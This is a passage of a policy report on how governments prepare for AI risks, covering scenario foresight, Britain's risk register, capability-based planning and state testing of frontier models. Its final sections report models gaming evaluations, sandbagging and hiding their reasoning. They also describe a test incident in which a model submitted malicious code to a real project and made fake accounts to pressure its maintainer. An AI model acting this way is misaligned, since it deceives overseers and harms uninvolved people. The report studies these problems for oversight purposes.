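In Transformation Economy, only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs, often on lower pay. If the grant costs £8,000 a person and 80% of those who retrain find work, the government pays £10,000 for each job found. If only 50% do, it pays £16,000, and far more people claim the grant. The levy also raises less, because payrolls shrink. Taxing profits instead would be difficult, since most of them go abroad. Courses in office skills would prepare people for jobs that employers are cutting, while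 the new openings are in manual and face-to-face work. Entry-level recruitment has collapsed, so many of the people in most need are school leavers and graduates who have never had a job.

Some changes would help in both scenarios, such as letting first-time jobseekers apply and choosing courses according to current vacancies. The financing problem appears in only one scenario and has no obvious solution, but officials would at least know about it several years early. They could also choose indicators to monitor, such as entry-level vacancies and the share of trainees finding work. If both fell for several quarters, conditions would be moving towards Transformation Economy.

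The test's results are only as reliable as the scenario's assumptions, such as the 50% re-employment rate. Officials can also test a plan against a sudden shock. In one of the British examples, the government and leading companies agree on safety checks for AI systems, but the checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in all its uses. Officials can use such exercises as a starting point for contingency plans.

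### Getting results to decision makers

The British government's chief scientific adviser chooses foresight topics partly on whether someone in government clearly wants the results. Sustainable Governance Indicators nevertheless concludes that Britain's problem is connecting foresight to routine decisions, rather than a lack of foresight. The health department's project shows how hard that connection is to judge. Its staff rewrote three scenarios for health and social care, interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies, and used the answers to refine the scenarios. The published case study describes the process in detail but names no decision that changed as a result.

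Other countries organise the work differently. Finland has a foresight unit in the prime minister's office, and its ministries publish reports on the future every four years. Its parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, so legislators can examine long-term questions without relying on ministers. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, is also in the prime minister's office. Estonia drew on Finland's example and created a Foresight Centre in its parliament under a dedicated law. After some years, the centre compares its old scenarios with what happened, and other countries would do well to do the same. In New Zealand, the law requires each department to publish a long-term briefing at least every three years, independently of its minister.

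A unit close to the head of government has the best access to decisions, but it may not survive a change of leader. Austria's chancellery dissolved its think tank, Think Austria, in early 2022, and Sweden's committee on technological innovation and ethics ended when the government changed later that year. Estonia's centre has a firmer legal basis but is only loosely connected to the ministries that write policy. New Zealand's duty covers every department, but departments need to fulfil it only once every three years. A department that described the best AI systems of March 2024 could have waited until March 2027 to revise its account, while the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete grew from minutes to many hours.

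Sustainable Governance Indicators scores countries out of 10 on whether central government can build up its capacity for foresight.

| Score | Examples |
|---|---|
| 9 | Denmark, Finland |
| 8 | Estonia, New Zealand, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| 7 | Canada, Norway, Spain, United States |
| 6 | France, Germany, Netherlands |
| 5 | Ireland, Israel, Japan |

These scores are a poor guide to whether anyone uses the foresight work. Finland scores 9, but the same assessment describes its planning as rigid and focused on single outcomes, its foresight unit's effect on the ministries as unclear, and meetings between innovation units and ministries as sporadic at best. The Netherlands scores 6, the same as Germany, although it has no central foresight unit and its then prime minister joked dismissively about politicians with a vision. Its scientific council for government policy still produced a major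 study of AI in 2021.

Tõnurist and Orlik's research for the OECD also found that governments rarely use anticipatory methods systematically or connect them well with policy. They list six things that help: support from leaders, skills, observation of trends, public participation, exchange of intelligence, and formal procedures. Only the observation of trends is scanning in the usual sense. The OECD's *AI’s potential futures* calls for more investment in AI foresight and counts governments' inability to keep up with technology among ten major risks of AI. In Britain and Finland, at least, the money would be better spent on getting ministries to use the scenarios they already have. One cheap way to do this would be to require every major AI policy proposal to include the results of a scenario test, so that a minister would at least see them before deciding.

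### Using AI for foresight

Foresight units increasingly use AI themselves. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 practitioners in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work. Of those, 69% used it to analyse trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for early signs of change. The benefit they named most often was saving time.

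Government was behind the private sector, where 93% of respondents thought they had the relevant skills, compared with only 53% in the public sector. Confidentiality rules and unclear guidance also held officials back. The true gap may be wider, because the respondents came from three professional networks and were probably keener on new methods than the average civil servant.

Respondents complained that AI invents facts and draws on existing knowledge when the task is to imagine something new. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025) warns that practitioners may spend more time checking output than thinking about the future, and may lose their skill at spotting patterns. AI's results in mathematics since mid-2025 have weakened the complaint about originality, but the worry about skills remains. If many governments scan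 with the same few commercial models, they may all miss the same things, including risks from those models.

### Forecasts with numbers

A government could instead ask forecasters for probabilities, but their recent record on AI is mixed. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

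| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a major open mathematical problem | around 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |
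| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | none (most forecasters) | none |

The last row is important for policy. Forecasters badly underestimated what AI could do, but they correctly predicted that the economy as a whole would not change much yet. A ministry that had predicted mass unemployment from the mathematics results would so far have been wrong.

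Todd attributes part of the error to progress speeding up in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread percentages. On the curve these tests tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can precede a very fast climb. Officials who see an AI system fail 96% of a dangerous-capability test could easily make the same mistake.

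Forecasts over a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%. The one large miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, an area where unexpected progress is a concern for governments. The two sets of results suggest that the choice of forecasters matters. Todd was among the more bullish members of one panel, yet he expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than the other survey's median forecast for the end of 2025.

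Numbers also make it possible to check a scenario afterwards. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, gave dates and figures, and Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. The British scenarios are harder to score but contain some measurable claims. In Transformation Economy, for instance, freely downloadable models are about 18 months behind the best. Officials could ask forecasters how likely such a gap is by a given date. This would give them early evidence of where AI is heading without requiring a probability for the whole scenario.

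Until recently this would have been slow and expensive. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts the cost of a superforecaster team at thousands of dollars and several weeks per problem. AI systems can now do much of the work. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. A foresight unit could therefore afford to update dozens of forecasts every week.

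Those contests mostly involve questions about what will happen. Ministers more often need to know what would happen if they acted, such as whether banning companion chatbots for children would reduce self-harm or just push teenagers towards foreign apps. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the problems that AI forecasters have yet to master. Such forecasts are also harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened under the option the government rejected. Officials still have to reason through these consequences themselves, and scenarios give them a disciplined way to do it.

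## From scenarios to contingency plans: risk registers and response capabilities

A contingency plan sets out which department takes charge in a particular emergency, which legal powers it can use and whom it has to call. No government can write one for every scenario that a foresight unit imagines, so many choose which to plan for with the help of a risk register, an official list of threats usually ranked by likelihood and impact. Britain's is a good one to study because the government publishes the method and most of the entries.

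### How Britain ranks its risks

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). For each risk, a lead department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department then scores the scenario's likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5, and expert panels review the result.

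*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out five likelihood bands: below 0.2% (a score of 1), 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. These are chances over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because such threats can change much faster. According to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*, officials scoring malicious risks for an earlier edition of the register considered how vulnerable the targets were and whether attackers had the intent and ability to succeed. In that edition, the top impact score, "catastrophic", meant more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds of damage.

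The 2026 register has 95 entries. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A national power cut is much less likely, but the government still counts it among the most significant risks because its impact would be catastrophic.

In its *Resilience Action Plan*, the UK government (2025) says that it plans for every risk in the NSRA through the lead department. A danger missing from the NSRA may therefore have no department with a duty to plan for it.

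### AI as a chronic risk

The register separates acute risks, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years, and it treats AI as chronic. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers AI and 25 other long-term problems. The government says it handles these separately because probability-based assessment works less well for systemic, lasting problems. It generally deals with chronic risks by changing policy and keeps its emergency machinery for acute ones.

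That is a reasonable way to classify job losses or a slow decline of trust in what people see online, but a poor way to classify an AI agent that copies itself onto rented servers, which officials might have to stop within hours. The register could handle both kinds of risk as it handles climate change, which is listed as a chronic risk, while the floods and heatwaves it makes worse have their own acute entries, with owners and plans. AI gets only part of this treatment. Departments must show how AI could worsen the acute risks they already own, so an AI-assisted attack on a water company has an owner. But none of the seven risks that the government added in July 2026 involves people losing control of an AI system.

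Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, said in a written answer in February 2026 that loss-of-control scenarios appear in a separate AI risk register at the science and technology department (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It is unclear whether an entry there brings the same duty to plan. The classified NSRA may also contain AI risks that the public version leaves out.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that the NSRA's method excludes the most worrying AI risks by design, because it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and anything with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The point about the two-year limit is partly out of date, since that limit now applies only to malicious risks. Their sources for the likelihood threshold date from 2018 and 2021, before much of the recent reform.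 But the bias they describe was real. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of the House of Lords committee that had examined the system said it was "completely deficient" at planning for long-term risks and biased against unlikely, high-impact ones.

A minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year would exclude few of the AI risks that worry experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm over five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming business as usual. A department that accepted those figures might have to rank AI alongside a pandemic. It could also reasonably object that the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and that Britain's share of such a worldwide loss might be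 only a few billion dollars.

Disagreement among experts is a bigger obstacle than the floor. If one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.5% and another at 20%, their estimates fall two bands apart, and officials have little past experience to help them choose between the two. Officials also have to agree on what a "reasonable" worst case would be for an event that has never happened.

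### The pandemic precedent

An influenza pandemic was the top risk on the British register from 2008 to 2020. Other governments regarded the system as a "gold standard", according to the official who ran it. In a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023), the opening speaker recalled that the assessment had also considered a coronavirus pandemic and had expected up to 100 deaths, whereas about 211,000 people had died by the time of the debate.

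The government had based its worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the response was ineffective because the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. A plan to find and isolate sick people cannot contain a disease that also spreads through people who feel well.

The ranking was right, although critics often use this story against ranking by likelihood. It placed a pandemic above every other risk ministers should prepare for, and a pandemic came. The mistake was to treat one kind of pandemic as representative of all the others. An AI plan could fail in the same way. If officials prepared only for criminals who use a chatbot to write malicious code, they would look for a culprit to arrest and an account to close. With an agent acting on nobody's instructions, there might be neither.

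The Cabinet Office (2026) reports in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, its account of the plan's first year, that the pandemic worst case now covers all five routes of transmission. It is also reviewing the NSRA's method, including whether to consider several scenarios for a risk, and expects to make changes from 2027. The Lords committee had wanted to go further, and PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* summarises the committee's recommendation as a move away from forecasting separate risks and towards general preparedness.

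### Planning by capability

General preparedness is hard to budget for until someone defines what it consists of. Capability-based planning, a method from defence, tries to define it. Planners ask what the state would need to be able to do in each of many possible futures, without first deciding which is most likely. The answers are response capabilities, specific things a government can do in a crisis, such as having a harmful AI service taken offline.

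The method depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. In the 2000s the US Department of Homeland Security derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The list therefore favoured capabilities for dealing with terrorism, and the same scenarios continued to shape it long after the threats had changed.

Mengesha and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce apply the method to AI and try to avoid this bias. They choose three yes-or-no questions, or axes, for each of four classes of threat.

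| Class of threat | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Do few or many hold the capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological threats using AI | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Do few or many hold the capability? |
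| Cyber threats using AI | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do few or many hold the capability? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three axes give eight combinations (2³) in each of the four classes, or 32 in all. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and preferred the more severe ones when several fitted. The paper gives the size of the resulting collection as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

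Each capability is a pair, a function applied to a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, means that the government can cut off an AI system that people are already using. The team listed 65 such pairs. To rate one against a scenario, an assessor first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable (D):** could a competent government improvise it in time, without having prepared it?
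- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it, because nothing realistic could take its place?

If the capability is not applicable, the assessor stops. Otherwise, the assessor also scores it from 1 to 3 for effectiveness (E) and from 1 to 3 for side effects (X). An X of 1 means that using the capability requires only money and effort. An X of 3 means severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger to begin with.

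Assessors must score each capability as if the government used it at the earliest moment when it would know that it should. A power to shut down a model therefore gets no credit for stopping a leak that nobody has noticed yet.

A government can then apply whatever decision rule it prefers to the same ratings. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, is at least partly effective and does not have severe side effects. For a capability *c* and scenarios *s*:

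NR(*c*) = |{*s* : A = 1 and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of scenarios in this set". In the following example, all the scenarios and ratings are invented.

| Scenario | Coordinate agencies | Cut off an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals exploit an AI system that hospitals also depend on | E = 2, X = 1: counts | E = 2, X = 3: does not count |
| An AI agent copies itself onto rented servers | E = 2, X = 1: counts | E = 3, X = 2: counts |
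| A pathogen that someone designed with AI is already spreading | E = 2, X = 1: counts | Not applicable |
| An official uses an AI system to rig benefit decisions | E = 2, X = 1: counts | E = 3, X = 2: counts |

Coordination scores 4 and cutting off a system scores 2, so the no-regret rule puts coordination first. A stricter rule might count only capabilities that change the course of the crisis (E = 3) without severe side effects. Coordination would then score 0, while cutting off a system would still score 2. A government that had invested only in coordination would have well-organised agencies but no way to stop the runaway agent.

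The term "no-regret" is too strong for this rule. The formula subtracts nothing for the first scenario, in which cutting off the system would hurt patients, although a government can hold a power and decide not to use it. The formula also omits the cost of building a capability. The deployability gate is not part of the formula either, but it helps with the next decision, because officials need to prepare in advance only what they could not improvise.

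### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method only on a small scale. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so themselves rather than asking a panel of independent experts. A full exercise would cover 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario (65 × 28), which would require thousands of judgements with several raters. They ran out of time, and they say they consider the results tentative.

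Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every decision rule. If more raters confirmed this, a government could start on coordination before agreeing on which AI risks are most likely. The exception was the rule that counts a capability only where it is decisive. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use was decisive in 32%, more than any other capability.

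The team recommends naming a lead institution for each class of AI crisis and checking which working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist, both of which take few resources. They cite research by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19 rather than beforehand. Britain seems to have work to do on assigning responsibility. In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy complained that it was unclear which departments were responsible for which parts of national security.

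The findings on loss of control are more worrying and less certain. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that having only part of the set may be no better than having none of it. Even a government with all 12 could still fail. If each independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 28% (0.9¹²).

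The figure of 12 is open to doubt because raters who called a capability indispensable were guessing about a kind of crisis that no government has faced, and because the team deliberately favoured severe scenarios. Responses to real emergencies also rarely succeed or fail completely. A government that could find a runaway system but not shut it down could at least warn hospitals and banks. The comparison between classes may be more reliable, because the same people rated all of them in the same way. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, against 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. The smaller gaps for biological and cyber threats are plausible, since governments already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres.

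### Testing the capabilities that exist

Britain already checks its general emergency capabilities. In the National Capabilities Assessment of 2026, the government examined whether each of its 23 response capabilities could cope with the register's worst cases. For the first time, the Cabinet Office also set up a red team to challenge the assessment's conclusions, with support from the Government Office for Science. The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office says only that it is addressing "systemic findings", so outsiders cannot tell which capabilities were weak.

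Mengesha and colleagues call this assessment the only current way Britain could prepare for an acute AI emergency. But because it uses the register's worst cases, it may miss a capability that only an AI emergency would require. Police, hospitals and cyber specialists may be well prepared for the consequences of an AI failure even though nobody has checked whether the government could halt the system causing them. A parallel assessment of local emergency planners has covered cyberattacks, telecoms, flooding and about a dozen other subjects, but the published list includes nothing specific to AI. The plan for AI agents that Narayan described to Parliament is still at an early stage.

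Exercises are a tougher test than assessments because officials have to act out their plans together and under time pressure. Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, ran over three main days and involved central departments, the devolved governments and local planners. Officials can use what they learn from an exercise before the full report is finished. Early findings from PEGASUS fed into a new pandemic strategy, which the government published in March 2026, several months before the full report was due.

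The next large exercise, Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, will take place in 2027. Defence Online (2026) reports that ministers and hundreds of officials will spend several days responding to simulated hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as cyberattacks and sabotage. The exercise is not about AI, but the organisers could easily add an AI element. Halfway through, for instance, they might tell participants that the attacking software is choosing its own targets and that its makers can no longer control it. This would test whether officials know whom to call at the cloud companies and whether any minister has the power to order a shutdown. The government is also revising its "War Books", the classified plans for direct threats to the country, which it last updated in 2004.

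### The case for ranking by likelihood

Every capability helps in some imaginable future, so ministers with limited money have the same problem deciding what to fund here as with the British AI scenarios, which also lack likelihoods. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found a similar omission in federal agencies' AI risk assessments for critical infrastructure sectors, none of which measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. GAO found that no agency had fully matched its protective measures to the risks, because the agencies had not established the level of risk.

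A method that leaves out likelihoods is not neutral either, because if all scenarios count equally, the choice of scenarios determines the result, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one capability helps in six loss-of-control scenarios and another helps in two cyberattack scenarios. The first scores higher, by six to two. But if each cyberattack scenario is ten times as likely as each loss-of-control scenario, the second should score higher, by 20 to 6. Creating a scenario for every combination of the axes makes this worse, because a far-fetched combination gets as much weight as one that happens every month.

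Supporters of the capability method can reply that the register's likelihoods are sometimes little better than guesses, and that a precise-looking number may lead officials to neglect a danger they do not understand. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* warned the Lords committee that Britain would probably be poorly prepared for the risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The pandemic entry also shows that a well-founded likelihood does not guarantee a good plan.

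The no-regret count is enough to justify a cheap measure, such as naming a lead department for AI emergencies. Officials considering an expensive one, such as a national system to trace and cut off rented computing power, could check whether its ranking changes under several sets of weights. If the system stays near the top even when a loss of control is assumed to be a hundred times less likely than a major cyberattack, they can recommend it without settling how likely either one is. If it drops, ministers who want to buy it will have to state the odds they are assuming.

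## Government testing of advanced AI systems

Ministers can state such odds more credibly if they know what current AI systems can do, but the companies that build the systems have most of that knowledge. AI security institutes test the systems so that governments don't have to rely on the companies' claims. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical specialists in October 2026, according to Narayan. Its website lists its tasks as studying what advanced AI can do and how it affects society, developing and testing ways to reduce the risks, and working with developers and other governments.

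### How an institute tests a model

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot that is already on sale, but a government testing institute usually wants to see a model before release, both with and without its safeguards. Tests with the safeguards on show what the public would get, while tests with them off show what the model could do for someone who had found a way around them. Only the developer can supply the version without safeguards, unless anyone can download the model.

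Testers then look for dangerous abilities. The cheapest method is to ask the model expert questions on subjects such as virology. A more realistic test gives the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a computer network the testers have built as a target. Experiments with people take longest but come closest to measuring harm. The AI Security Institute used large-scale experiments to study how chatbots persuade people, and *Science* published the results.

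A model may score poorly only because testers asked in the wrong way. To guard against this, testers vary the instructions, add tools and allow many attempts, a practice called elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds at a simulated attack 5% of the time. A single attempt would probably fail, but a tester or a real attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

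The institute's staff test safeguards by trying to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, which is known as jailbreaking. A successful attempt reveals a weakness, but staff learn little from failed ones, because a trick that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row (0.99³⁰⁰) and would still succeed about 1,000 times in 100,000 attempts by the public. Peter Wallich, formerly the institute's senior AI risk manager, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that such exercises have shown that models can get past safeguards "in ways institutions were not fully expecting".

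The developer receives the findings, ideally in time to fix problems before release, and ministers get an opinion independent of the developer. Wallich and a colleague at the institute also developed training on frontier AI that over 400 civil servants have taken.

### What a result can trigger

A developer can respond to a bad test result by delaying the model or strengthening its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies themselves decided to add safeguards to new models in 2025, after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

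Governments can also act without the developer's agreement. If tests show that models have become good at finding flaws in software, departments can use them to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Two British pilot projects did this, and Narayan told Parliament that they found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. The government is now urgently extending the programme.

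The AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of closed models with those of models that anyone can download. Two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. After a worrying result in a closed model, defenders may therefore have about half a year to prepare before criminals can run a similar model on their own machines, where no company can switch it off.

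The British institute cannot stop a release. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told AI companies that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, but a company could ignore this appeal without breaking any law on testing. A good test result also does not certify that a model is safe, because it covers only one version of the model, with the tools the testers gave it, and only the dangers they thought to look for.

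### Britain's negotiated access

In September 2026 the British institute nearly lost access to the most important models. Press reports indicated that it would not be able to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The companies may have had little choice. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites *The Telegraph* in describing a White House decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The White House was reversing that decision by 11 October.

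The next day, Narayan announced that Britain had kept its pre-release access after several weeks of talks with the companies and the US government. Some of the talks took place at a royal gathering of AI developers in Scotland and others at the United Nations in New York. The institute was already testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Google had by then begun to release that model. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on 1 October that it was going first to a select group of cybersecurity specialists. At least some of the British testing therefore took place after Google had given the model to vetted outsiders. Such a restricted release is a sensible compromise if the institute finishes testing before the public gets access. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has sections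 on independent outside testing for cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump's executive order on AI security, signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly states that it creates no licensing or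 preclearance requirement.

Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that companies typically release a model to the public only after the partner stage, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that even the shorter, voluntary review may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. That fear was realistic, since the government also used export controls that month against models already on the market.

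The order left the details to a separate framework, which officials finished by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

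Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also wanted to know who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was relying on. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. One of them was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

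There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to pass, and an attacker might learn which abilities worry the government. There is much less apparent reason to withhold the scheme's legal basis or how the government chooses the companies that get early access. Without seeing the framework, outsiders also can't tell what happens when a model does badly.

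### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for all AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board supervision, but set no dates.

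Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates, which came on 3 December after the companies met a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
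| Make public a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These are quick deadlines for easy steps. A company can meet the second one by signing a contract, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reduced the terms of the accord to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is a little harsh, since an outside auditor with good access could check every month whether a company follows its own procedures, which a government tester with 30 days cannot do. But the company hires the auditor, which may hesitate to fail a client it depends on for fees. According to Open Magazine's *Super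 Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act identifies these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the Act.

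Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents, including its test results. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer has to provide access, if necessary to the source code. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that the British institute does not have and the American order does not grant.

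These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how well they work. They are also better suited to models already on the market than to unreleased ones. A developer does not need the Office's approval to release a model, and the usual sequence of requesting documents, finding them inadequate and demanding access could easily take longer than the time between model releases.

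### What tests miss

Testers can run thousands of automated questions in thirty days, but recruiting volunteers for a careful human experiment may alone take longer. Wallich told GovInsider that some risks appear only when companies and agencies are using a system, and that evaluation tends to lag behind deployment. A model that was harmless at first may behave differently once its developer connects it to customers' email and bank accounts.

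Models that recognise tests would remain a problem even if testers had more time. Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model might notice, for instance, that a company in its instructions does not exist, and then behave more carefully than it would for a real customer. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill. Google discusses both possibilities in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Testers can look for signs of such behaviour in the reasoning a model writes as it works, but the British institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

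One remedy is to make tests more realistic, but such tests can cause damage outside the test environment. In July 2026 the British institute was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

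Testers turned off the safeguards because they hide what a model can do, and gave the model internet access because people worry about models that have it. Together, these settings let a test reach somebody who had not agreed to take part. An institute could require a person to approve anything a model sends to the outside world, but this would slow the test down. It could instead build an imitation of the internet, but this would give the model more clues that it was being tested.

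The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A test that only asks a model about its values would have missed this. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation they took to be real.

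### The GAO test of four chatbots

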